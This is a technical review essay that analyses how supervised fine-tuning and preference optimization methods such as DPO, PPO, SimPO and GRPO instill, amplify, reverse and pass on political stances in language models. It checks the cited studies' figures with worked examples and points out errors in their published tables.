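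The claim that PPO largely preserves SFT stances doesn't hold for the models trained on Alpaca. In the published tables, PPO raised opposition in the oppose condition by 0.37 on immigration, 0.35 on abortion, 0.42 on climate change and 0.54 on economic and social policy. It moved the model further toward opposition than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. Its effect was again small in the support condition, but the Alpaca model already supported most of these positions and had less room to move.

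The penalty and the learning rate were the same as for the WildChat models, so neither can explain the difference. PPO's dependence on the model's own answers might explain it. DPO learns from opposing answers already in the dataset, while PPO can reward an opposing answer only after the model has generated one. The WildChat model answered mostly with neutral text, whereas the Alpaca model usually took a side, so it probably generated more opposing answers.

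PPO sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes rare stances rarer because it raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 before rescaling. Suppose a single token decides the stance, with a probability of 0.05 for opposition and 0.95 for support. The chance of opposition falls to about 0.015, and a batch of 32 answers has only about a 38 percent chance of containing an opposing one.

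The reward model's scores for the WildChat model's answers may also have been uninformative. It was trained on pairs in which both answers took a side, so nothing in its training determined how it should score a disclaimer or a balanced summary. If it gave most neutral answers similar scores, those scores gave PPO little basis for changing the model. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this, but they could by recording the stance and reward of every answer that PPO samples.

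### Does DPO favor stances the model already has?

Bhatia and colleagues propose that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the SFT model already expresses, but only partly shifts the model toward one it does not express. They say this is because the gradient is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred response a high probability.

At the first step, the margin $m$ is zero for every pair, so the loss function gives each pair the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \beta/2$. A chosen answer with a reference probability of one in a million gets the same weight as one with a probability of one half.

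Equal pushes can still produce unequal changes in probability. Suppose the SFT model supports immigration with a probability of 0.40 and opposes it with a probability of 0.05, which is compatible with the published changes. Now add 3 to the log-odds of whichever stance the labels favor:

| Stance that training favors | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Opposition | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

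These are the two changes Bhatia and colleagues measured on immigration. The starting points are guesses, so the match alone proves nothing. But it shows that equally strong gradients in opposite directions could make one stance nearly universal and leave the other at about half.

They also write that the model did not adopt opposition as its dominant stance on immigration, but the published magnitudes make this doubtful. Opposition was at least 0.03 after SFT, because SimPO later lowered it by that amount, so DPO must have raised it to at least 0.49. Even at 0.49, opposition would be nearly tied with neutral.

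The wider results give the amplification account mixed support. In Llama-3-3B fine-tuned on WildChat, DPO raised opposition by an average of 0.49 across the 11 topics in the oppose condition and raised support by 0.42 in the support condition. Under the amplification account, support should have risen more than opposition, since the model began with more support than opposition on most topics, although support also had less room to rise. On abortion, DPO raised opposition from below 0.10 to above 0.90.

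Qwen3-4B fits the account better. On average, DPO raised its opposition by only 0.23 and its support by 0.44. On climate change, the oppose condition lowered Qwen's support by 0.37, but 0.28 of that moved to neutral and just 0.08 to opposition. The training data and settings were the same for both models, so either something in Qwen's pretraining made opposition harder to learn or its starting probabilities were lower.

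### The disagreement over β

Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO produces less drift because the model stays closer to the reference model. The standard derivation implies the opposite. DPO comes from rearranging the PPO solution above, so a larger $\beta$ should keep the model closer to the reference in both methods.

If opposition is the preferred answer in 90 percent of otherwise similar pairs and support in the other 10 percent, the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.9$, where $m$ is the increase in the log-odds of opposition. This gives $m \approx 2.2/\beta$, so the log-odds rise by 22 when $\beta = 0.1$ but by only 4.4 when $\beta = 0.5$.

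The synthetic data were unanimous, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as $m$ grows. A larger $\beta$ should still limit drift because pairs lose their influence sooner. At $m = 20$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is about 0.12 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.00005 for $\beta = 0.5$.

Bhatia and colleagues say that an experiment with different values of $\beta$ confirmed their description. A short run could give that result under plain gradient descent, because the gradient is proportional to $\beta$ and a small value would produce small steps. But Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, largely removes this effect by dividing each gradient by its recent typical size. So either something else explains the finding, or the text has the direction backwards. The finding is therefore not a good reason for a developer to lower $\beta$ to protect a model's stances.

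### SimPO and the learning rate

SimPO has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Bhatia and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Dividing by length keeps a long answer from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens to predict.

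SimPO's weight on a pair depends on the model's current preference, even at the first step. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one. The expression in brackets is 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the pair's weighting factor is $\sigma(0.1)$, or about 0.52. If the two values are swapped, the expression is −0.9 and the factor is about 0.71. SimPO should therefore push somewhat harder against a model's existing stance than in favor of it. The published results show the opposite, with clear increases in support and almost none in opposition.

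Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the target margin, $\gamma$, keeps SimPO's effect modest, but changing $\gamma$ in their follow-up experiment left the drift largely the same. The learning rate, which was 20 times lower for SimPO than for DPO, may be a simpler explanation.

With Adam, the learning rate roughly limits how far each parameter can move in one step, so multiplying it by the number of steps gives a crude measure of how far parameters can move during a run. The table shows this measure relative to the PPO and SimPO runs on the synthetic pairs, which are set to 1.

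| Run | Steps | Peak learning rate | Relative movement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on WildChat | 5,994 | 0.00002 | 271 |
| SFT on Alpaca | 1,097 | 0.00002 | 50 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 5,710 | 0.00001 | 129 |
| PPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback | 5,710 | 0.0000005 | 6 |
| DPO on synthetic pairs | 886 | 0.00001 | 20 |
| PPO or SimPO on synthetic pairs | 886 | 0.0000005 | 1 |

These ratios overstate the differences in some ways, because steps in a long run partly cancel one another and PPO often makes several updates from each batch of answers. PPO's large effect on the Alpaca model also shows that a low learning rate doesn't always prevent drift. Still, a comparison in which SFT had 271 times SimPO's allowance is weak evidence of which training objective affects stances more.

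The settings follow common recommendations, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to what developers will see with pairs like these. To rank the algorithms themselves, researchers would need to try several learning rates for each and compare models that had moved equally far from the SFT model, measured, for example, by KL divergence.

The timing of SimPO's drift is consistent with slow, unfinished training. The appendix lists its drift time for support for immigration as 1.00, compared with 0.45 for DPO. The stance therefore came close to its peak only at the end of the SimPO run, and a longer run might well have moved the model further.

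### Errors in the published figures

The main text of *Value Drifts* gives a different drift time, 0.34, for the same SimPO result, but the appendix lists 0.34 as the drift time for PPO. The main text also describes SimPO's drift times as smaller than DPO's, while a figure caption describes SimPO's drift as slower. The appendix matches the caption.

Other slips are easy to resolve. The text describes DPO's 0.46 on immigration as a change in support, but the appendix shows that it was a change in opposition and that support fell by 0.06. The list of instructions for generating answers gives "support climate change action" as both the supporting and the opposing value. This is probably a copying error, because the published sample of an opposing answer argues against drastic climate policies, and training on such answers raised opposition.

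The Alpaca results have a more serious problem. In the preprint's appendix, the tables for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B contain identical drift magnitudes for every topic, method and condition, 198 numbers in all. Two different models could not plausibly produce this by chance, so one table must repeat the other's values, and we can't tell from the numbers which model they describe. PPO's shift of 0.37 on immigration is therefore evidence about only one of the two models and can't count as a replication.

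The preprint's SFT tables have a similar oddity. The drift times for the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models match on every topic, including unusual values such as 1.00 for opposition on work. The drift magnitudes differ slightly, so the tables aren't simple copies, but the timing results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

None of this affects the finding that DPO can greatly change a model's stances. The WildChat tables for Llama and Qwen contain different numbers and show large DPO effects in both models, and a later version of the paper repeats those values. The general statement about PPO has weaker support, because the only published results for Alpaca contradict it and also need correcting.

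### Making partisan models on purpose

Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, used SFT and then DPO to make language models argue for Belgian political parties. They wanted to simulate the coalition talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election. They think ordinary assistants are poor at this because human feedback has trained them to be neutral and agreeable.

They split each party's manifesto into passages that each covered one theme and gave them to Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. For each policy commitment, Gemma wrote a question that a citizen might ask, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The chosen answer restated the commitment in the party's own voice, with "we will" instead of "the party proposes". The rejected answer either argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a position.

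A separate adapter (a small set of trainable parameters added to the model) then learned each party's answers. SFT made five passes over the chosen answers, and DPO made three passes over the full pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. The DPO learning rate was half the rate Bhatia and colleagues used.

Van Mulders and colleagues added DPO because, they argue, SFT only makes the party's answers more likely and leaves the model's tendency toward neutrality in place, so the model becomes neutral again under hostile questioning. This is close to the opposite of the claim that SFT sets stances. DPO can penalize neutral answers directly. The data Van Mulders and colleagues used suit this better than the synthetic pairs of Bhatia and colleagues, in which neutral answers were neither chosen nor rejected.

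Their simulation doesn't show whether DPO was necessary. In three runs, the nationalist N-VA had the most influence on the final agreement, ahead of CD&V and Open Vld. But at every turn the system also searched the party's manifesto and added relevant passages to the prompt, so the models could have taken their positions from those passages. The researchers also found that an untuned model acting as coalition broker favored moderate parties even when it had figures on each party's bargaining power, while a party-tuned broker followed those figures. However, this compares a model without fine-tuning to one with both SFT and DPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. Putting hostile questions to the SFT-only and DPO versions without the manifesto passages would test their argument properly.

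### Training a model not to take sides

Most commercial developers don't want their assistants to take sides. In 2023, OpenAI instructed its reviewers to avoid taking positions on controversial topics, so neutral answers should have won comparisons with partisan ones. Preference optimization, which can make a model partisan, would then push it toward neutrality because the chosen answers would be the balanced ones.

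The rejected answers in such a dataset need to come from both sides. In the toy model with three stances, suppose an assistant supports immigration with probability 0.60, is neutral with probability 0.30 and opposes it with probability 0.10. To correct this lean, a developer trains it on pairs that prefer neutral answers to supportive ones. If training raises the neutral score by 1 and lowers the support score by 1, the probabilities become 0.19 for support, 0.72 for neutral and 0.09 for opposition. The model is much more neutral, but opposition now makes up 31 percent of the answers that take a side, up from 14 percent. With enough further training on the same pairs, the model would rarely take a side, but would mostly oppose immigration when it did.

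SFT can make this training easier. PPO can reward balanced answers only if the model samples them, and a model that has already learned to write them will produce many. A developer could therefore use SFT to teach the form of a balanced answer, then use preference pairs to make the model produce it more consistently.

Later preference training can undo the effects of SFT. Sun and colleagues found that DPO lowered the safety-related values that SFT had raised in Olmo 3. DPO could also make a model less even-handed if the chosen answers tend to be more direct and opinionated than the SFT model's own. A developer would need to repeat the stance test after DPO to detect this.

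## Whether further training can reverse a stance

DPO can reverse a language model's lean when every preference pair favors the other side, but real datasets are rarely so one-sided. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested which kinds of further training remove a lean found after SFT, and how much opposing data that takes. They varied the share of opposing answers in steps of ten percentage points under several sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO.

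### Eleven mixtures and five sequences

The questions came from OpinionQA. The researchers compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint.

Training used half of the questions in each comparison (100 for party) and left out the rest. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, helped produce 25 rewordings of each training question, giving 2,500 examples for party. The models trained on the rewordings and then answered the questions in their original form.

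The eleven mixtures ranged from 0 to 100 percent of one group's answers. With a 30 percent Democratic share, for example, 30 percent of SFT examples use the Democratic answer. In DPO, every pair contains both groups' answers, and the Democratic one is the chosen answer in 30 percent of pairs. In GRPO, the model answers each prompt eight times, and the reward goes to Democratic answers with 30 percent probability and to Republican ones otherwise.

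Liu and colleagues ran five sequences, listed in the table below, on three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. SFT always came first because it taught the base models to reply with an option number. To test how lopsided data affects each sequence, they used balanced data in every stage except the last.

### Models that lean further than their data

The agreement score is the share of a model's matching answers that match the first group. If $p$ is that group's share of the training data, the amplification score is

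$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A positive score means the model is further from balance than its data. For example, SFT on 60 percent Democratic answers gave Llama an agreement score of 0.72, so the amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40 percent Democratic answers, agreement was 0.26 and amplification was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

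The table averages the published scores over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight lopsided mixtures from 10 to 90 percent.

| Sequence | Questions covered in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On the covered questions, all but one of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and sequence had positive scores, the exception being Qwen on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO. Models also moved toward the majority view on held-out questions, though by less than expected from the data. Mixing in up to five times as many general-knowledge questions during SFT only slightly reduced the amplification.

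Sequences ending in GRPO amplified least, but they didn't necessarily learn the mixture more faithfully. A last stage with no effect would leave agreement near 0.5 and produce an average score of −0.25, so a score near zero could come from averaging weak learning on some questions with exaggeration on others.

Some of the amplification comes from the scoring. After SFT on 60 percent Democratic answers, a model should give Democratic answers a probability of about 0.60. But the agreement score counts only the most probable option, so a model that favored the Democratic answer 60–40 on every question would score 1. If the researchers assigned answers to the 25 rewordings at random, a model that gave each question's most common training answer would score about 0.85. Llama scored 0.72, which is less extreme.

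Liu and colleagues checked this with a second score that uses the full probabilities. Amplification was lower for every sequence, especially for SFT, but it didn't disappear. The second score can also exaggerate a lean, because the real groups often have similar views. Suppose 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that gives this option a probability of 0.60 has matched its training data exactly, yet it gets the highest possible Democratic score because 0.60 is above the Democrats' 55 percent.

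There is better reason to think the amplification is real for DPO. The earlier 6-to-4 example showed that a modest majority of pairs can bring a model close to full support. When the last stage used balanced data, the three sequences that include DPO also left the models much more confident than SFT alone did.

Amplification largely disappeared when the models learned to write a short argument before answering. Their agreement scores then roughly followed the proportions in the data. They still learned to favor one side, and after writing the argument they were almost certain of their answer. Perhaps small differences between questions tipped the opening of the argument toward one side or the other, which would produce a mix of answers even though the models were confident in each one.

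### How much opposing data it takes

The reversal experiment started from eleven Llama models, each trained on a different party mixture in SFT, whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then varied the mixture in the last stage of training to find the one at which each model agreed equally with both parties.

The results for the two most extreme starting models show the differences. Here "neutral" means an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6, and each percentage is the share of answers in the last stage that opposed the model's lean.

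| Last stage | Starting from all-Republican data | Starting from all-Democratic data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Neutral at 50%, reversed from 60% | Neutral at 50%, reversed from 60% |
| DPO | Neutral at 70%, reversed from 80% | Lean remains at 60%, reversed from 70% |
| GRPO | Still Republican at 100% | Neutral from 80%, never reversed |

A second round of SFT brought all eleven models to equal agreement at a mixture between 40 and 60 percent, and did the same for Qwen and OLMo.

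Much of the difference between SFT and DPO comes from their loss functions. SFT moves a model's probabilities toward the proportions in the data, whatever their starting values, so balanced data move every model toward a probability of 0.5.

DPO instead measures change from the reference model, which in this experiment is the SFT model that already has the lean. If $q$ is the share of pairs that favor the answer the model currently avoids, and $d$ is the increase in that answer's log-odds, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta d) = q$. With balanced data, $q = 0.5$, so the loss is lowest when $d = 0$ and the lean is unchanged, which is close to what happened.

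Removing the lean requires $d$ to equal the log-odds $L$ of the original preference, so $q = \sigma(\beta L)$. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If a model preferred the Republican answer by 99 to 1, $L \approx 4.6$ and about 61 percent of the pairs must favor the Democratic answer. For a preference of 9,999 to 1, the share rises to 72 percent. These shares fit the thresholds in the table, though the training runs may have stopped before reaching the lowest loss. With $\beta = 0.5$, removing even the 99-to-1 preference would require about 91 percent.

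The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO or GRPO. SFT and DPO used the same batch size and number of passes, so SFT could move the parameters much further. But raising DPO's learning rate shouldn't make it remove a lean when the data is balanced, because the starting model already has the lowest loss.

### Why GRPO can leave a lean in place

If all the answers that GRPO samples for a prompt choose the same option, their rewards barely differ and the model learns almost nothing from them. Suppose a model gives the Republican option a probability of 0.99 and the Democratic one 0.01. At the sampling temperature of 0.7 that Liu and colleagues used, the Republican probability rises to about 0.9986, and all eight answers sampled for a prompt are Republican about 99 percent of the time.

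The GRPO training used a KL coefficient of zero, so no penalty held these models near their starting point. The results show that a stance can survive simply because the model seldom generates an alternative that training could reward. This may help explain why PPO barely moved the mostly neutral WildChat model in the earlier experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, where the KL penalty seemed too weak to be the reason.

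Similar results appear in research on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks, such as math problems, with either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, GRPO preserved older abilities much better. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

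SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels as close as possible to the model's existing predictions, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting. SFT probably replaces a political lean so easily because it can train a model on answers that the model would almost never have given.

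Leans were harder to remove from models trained with both DPO and GRPO. When the order was SFT, DPO and then GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models never reached equal agreement at any mixture in the last stage. When GRPO came before DPO, the numbers were 3 for Llama, 7 for Qwen and 0 for OLMo. But these models had two stages of lopsided training before the last one, while the two-stage models had one, so the extra training may have strengthened the lean regardless of the methods.

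### Opinions or option numbers

The models may have learned mainly which number to give rather than which opinion to express. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options at test time, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed too, and models trained on more Democratic answers often gave more Republican ones. This would happen if a model had learned to answer "1" to a question and kept doing so after "1" came to mean the opposite.

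A second round of SFT could therefore appear to change the model's political outlook when it had only taught the model new numbers for 100 familiar questions. The results on held-out questions don't rule this out, since a general habit of choosing high or low numbers could also carry over to them. On religion, for example, the evangelical answer had the higher number on 67 percent of the training questions.

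Labeling the options with letters weakened the effect of the mixture only a little after SFT but much more after DPO or GRPO. So SFT seems to have taught the models something less tied to the exact format.

The comparison of training methods is still useful because the SFT and DPO losses are calculated the same way whether the answers are opinions or arbitrary numbers. It is much less clear what the experiment implies about stances in free text. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO reversed a lean on climate change in open-ended answers, but they used unanimous data and did not test how large a majority was necessary. The reversal experiment also reports results only for questions covered in training, so it can't show whether correcting a model's answers to those questions would correct its lean on others.

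### How stable a reversed lean is

Two models with the same agreement score can react differently to further changes. Liu and colleagues tested this on 297 versions of Llama that had gone through two or three stages of training. In one test, they halved the change that the last stage had made to the model's weights. In another, they fine-tuned the model on 40 examples that favored the opposing party, then tested it on different questions.

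They measured the flip rate, which is the share of answers matching the model's preferred party that switched to the other party's answer. In two-stage models, halving the last change flipped 0.00 to 0.01 of answers on average where the last stage had kept the original lean, but 0.48 to 0.59 where it had reversed it. The method used in the last stage made a large difference:

| Last stage | Original lean | Halved change: lean kept | Halved change: lean reversed | 40 examples: lean kept | 40 examples: lean reversed |
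|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Republican | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SFT | Democratic | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Republican | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| DPO | Democratic | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

We should expect halving the weight change from the last training stage to affect reversed leans more, because it moves a model back toward its starting point. Suppose DPO changes the log-odds of a Democratic answer from −9 to +3, and halving the weight change also halves the change in log-odds. The log-odds would then be −3, making a Republican answer more likely again. If DPO had instead moved the log-odds from −9 to −6, halving would put them at −7.5, which still strongly favors a Republican answer.

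Fine-tuning on 40 examples is a fairer test because it gives each model a similar push. Leans that DPO had reversed were much less stable than those it had kept, but leans that SFT had reversed from Republican to Democratic were almost as stable as those it had kept, with flip rates of 0.21 and 0.19 respectively. So SFT seems to replace a lean more thoroughly than DPO, though the higher learning rate could again be part of the reason.

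*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes a related rebound. When a model was fine-tuned against its earlier post-training, such as a safe model trained on unsafe answers, it quickly moved back toward its pretrained behavior.

Liu and colleagues also tested prompts that urged a model toward the other party's answer. Models whose first SFT stage had given them a clear lean generally changed fewer answers than those that had started with balanced data. This was true even of many models whose lean had since changed.

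### Leans that pass to other models

A model can also pass its political lean to other models trained on its answers. Liu and colleagues tested whether this happens even when none of the questions are political. They paired Llama teachers with opposite leans and had each answer 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: WinoGrande (working out what a sentence refers to), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers and compared the students of the two teachers.

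| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Students (Llama-3.2-3B) | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Students (Qwen3-1.7B) | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Students (OLMo-2-1B) | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |

A gap of 100 points would mean that one model always agreed with the first group and the other always agreed with the second. The students' gaps are small enough that one from a single pair could easily be noise, but each figure averages 45 pairs of teachers and datasets, and the average gap was positive for every sequence, dataset, comparison and student model.

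Students also picked up leans from MMLU, which uses letters, and GSM8K, which uses written solutions, so copying a habit of choosing certain option numbers does not seem to fully explain the transfer. The teachers did have strong habits of this kind on WinoGrande, where their share of "1" answers ranged from 13 to 95 percent.

Researchers have found similar effects in "subliminal learning", in which a student acquires a teacher's preference from apparently unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences written by a teacher that had been told to love a particular animal. Some students came to favor the same animal when the researchers trained low-rank adapters, but the effect disappeared when the researchers updated all the model's parameters. They didn't find the effect in Llama 3.1.

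Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the smallest adapters transfer preferences best when the learning rate is tuned for each adapter size, correcting the claim that medium-sized adapters do. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With much more data, full fine-tuning could produce the effect too.

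Liu and colleagues trained their students with adapters, so full fine-tuning might produce even smaller gaps. Their results are also somewhat odd for subliminal learning, which is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model. The teachers were Llama models, but the OLMo students had a larger gap on covered questions than the Llama students. Whatever the mechanism, the effect was far too weak to reproduce the teacher's lean, and SFT data that express opinions directly are a much larger concern.

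### Persistence under DPO and replacement under SFT

These results support the claim that a stance acquired in SFT can survive preference optimization. In the most extreme models, it survived DPO even when 60 percent of the pairs opposed it. But a second round of SFT on balanced data removed every lean the researchers tested, so the results don't show that SFT makes a stance permanent.

The effects of DPO, like those of SFT, can persist through later DPO. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two rounds of DPO with different aims. After DPO for harmlessness, the model's preference for the more harmless answer was stronger than the original model's on 67.0 percent of test pairs, where 50 percent would mean no overall change. A second round for helpfulness reduced this to 61.4 percent. When the order was reversed, the figure for helpfulness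 fell from 66.1 to 55.4 percent. With a different dataset that taught harmlessness much more strongly, later training for helpfulness had almost no effect on harmlessness. How much of the earlier training persisted therefore depended heavily on the data.

GRPO doesn't always preserve the effects of earlier training either. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2 percent on the English questions of a benchmark of animal-related moral reasoning. SFT on general helpfulness data cut this to 35.7 percent, while the score after SFT on code was 65.2 percent. After GRPO, the scores on the full multilingual benchmark were 15.4 percent with helpfulness prompts and 30.3 percent with code. Both are below the starting model's 38.6 percent on the non-English questions, which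 were harder for it than the English ones.

None of that later training was intended to oppose compassion for animals. The benchmark also measures how well a model reasons and expresses concern, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the model had adopted an opposing view. Still, the result suggests that GRPO won't necessarily preserve a value just because it preserved option choices in the Kyoto experiments. The rewards in those experiments concerned the same questions that the researchers tested, whereas ordinary helpfulness training can change how a model answers almost anything.

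SFT always came first in the Kyoto experiments, so they can't show whether it would also replace a lean that DPO had created. The loss functions suggest that it would. To test this, researchers could teach a model the answer format with balanced SFT, give it a lean with DPO, and then apply another round of balanced SFT. The result would matter for pipelines like DeepSeek's R1, in which a large round of SFT follows reinforcement learning. If the later SFT data cover a contested topic, they could determine the model's stance on it even if an earlier stage had taught the opposite.

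## What is already present after pretraining

Comparing SFT with preference optimization can't show whether a stance was present before either stage began. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that values may enter during pretraining, but leave that question to others. The Gemini comparison has the same limitation because it does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT.

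The idea that political leanings begin in pretraining predates the claim about SFT. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov with showing that political biases in pretraining data carry over into the tasks a model later performs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) disputes the common assumption that pretraining yields a fairly neutral model whose values come mainly from later stages.

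### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

The most detailed study of political text in training data is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with public pretraining datasets that do not overlap. Only Olmo 3 also has public post-training data and checkpoints. They drew a random sample of up to 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining dataset and up to 200,000 from most of the others, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models classified each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

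| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

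The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text is much higher in the SFT data than in Dolma 3 because the share of right-leaning text falls by about five-sixths, while the share of left-leaning text falls by only about 40 percent.

These ratios may be too low. On human-labeled news articles, the classifier identified 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, and it often mistook the rest for neutral. Ceron and colleagues also checked the pretraining ratios by matching documents to 94 American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of the matched documents, but this check adds little because 74 of the 94 outlets (79 percent) were left-leaning.

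The ratio for the DPO data is the hardest to interpret, because a lean that both answers in a pair share largely cancels out.

### Correlations between data and models

Ceron and colleagues next measured the stance of the documents on eight policy issues. For each issue, a language model labeled documents as supporting or opposing the policy, and the dataset's stance is

$$S = \frac{n_{\text{support}} - n_{\text{oppose}}}{n_{\text{support}} + n_{\text{oppose}}}$$

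so 300 supporting and 100 opposing documents would give 0.5. They measured the models' own stances on the same issues with the statements from voting-advice applications.

All six datasets leaned the same way on every issue. The Olmo 3 checkpoints also leaned the same way as one another, from the base model onward. They generally favored social welfare, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and they opposed free-market economics, restrictions on migration and cuts in public spending. The stance on law and order was weak in most of the data and most of the models.

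The researchers then correlated each model's eight stances with those of its training data:

| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | Dolci SFT | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | Dolci DPO | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
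| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

They conclude that the match between data and model is already in place after pretraining, since the correlation is hardly higher after SFT. They also say that correlations can't establish causation, and there are other reasons for caution.

Each correlation is based on only eight issues, so the intervals are wide. The four intervals for Olmo 3 overlap almost completely, so we can't tell whether the match improved, stayed the same or got slightly worse after SFT.

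The wording of the issues also raises the correlations. Support for four of the policies is left-wing, and support for the other four is right-wing, so any left-leaning dataset or model will tend to have four positive scores and four negative ones. Suppose every score has the left-wing sign and a size between 0.2 and 0.8, drawn uniformly and independently for the data and the model. The average size is 0.5, which makes the covariance 0.5² = 0.25. The sizes have a variance of 0.6²/12 = 0.03, so each set of scores has a variance of 0.28. The expected correlation is about 0.25/0.28, or 0.89, so a correlation near 0.9 may show only that the data and the model both lean left, even if the strengths of their stances are unrelated.

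The datasets are also too alike to separate. The four pretraining datasets have an average correlation with one another of 0.96. For Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb the figure is 0.956, and this limits how different Olmo 3's correlations with the two can be. Its lowest possible correlation with RefinedWeb is

$$0.92 \times 0.956 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.92^2)(1 - 0.956^2)} \approx 0.76$$

The highest is 0.99, so the Olmo 3 base model must match RefinedWeb fairly well without having trained on it, and could match it better than Falcon 2 does. The same problem affects the comparison between stages, because when pretraining, SFT and DPO data all lean the same way, a correlation can't show which of them gave the model its stance.

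The Pythia base model slightly favored restricting migration, while the documents in the Pile, its pretraining data, leaned the other way. This mismatch on one issue is weak evidence against an effect of pretraining data because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

### Direction and strength

A stance has a direction (which side the model takes) and a strength (how consistently it takes that side). The Olmo 3 results suggest that the direction was present before post-training, at least on the six issues where the base model had a statistically significant stance, but they don't show that the strength was present too.

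A correlation can't measure how strong a model's stances are, because multiplying them all by five leaves the correlation unchanged. Measured by magnitude, Olmo 3's stances were generally stronger after SFT, though some of that increase probably comes from the model learning to answer the questions at all. The SFT data also had a significantly stronger stance than the pooled pretraining data on five of the eight issues, compared with three for the DPO data.

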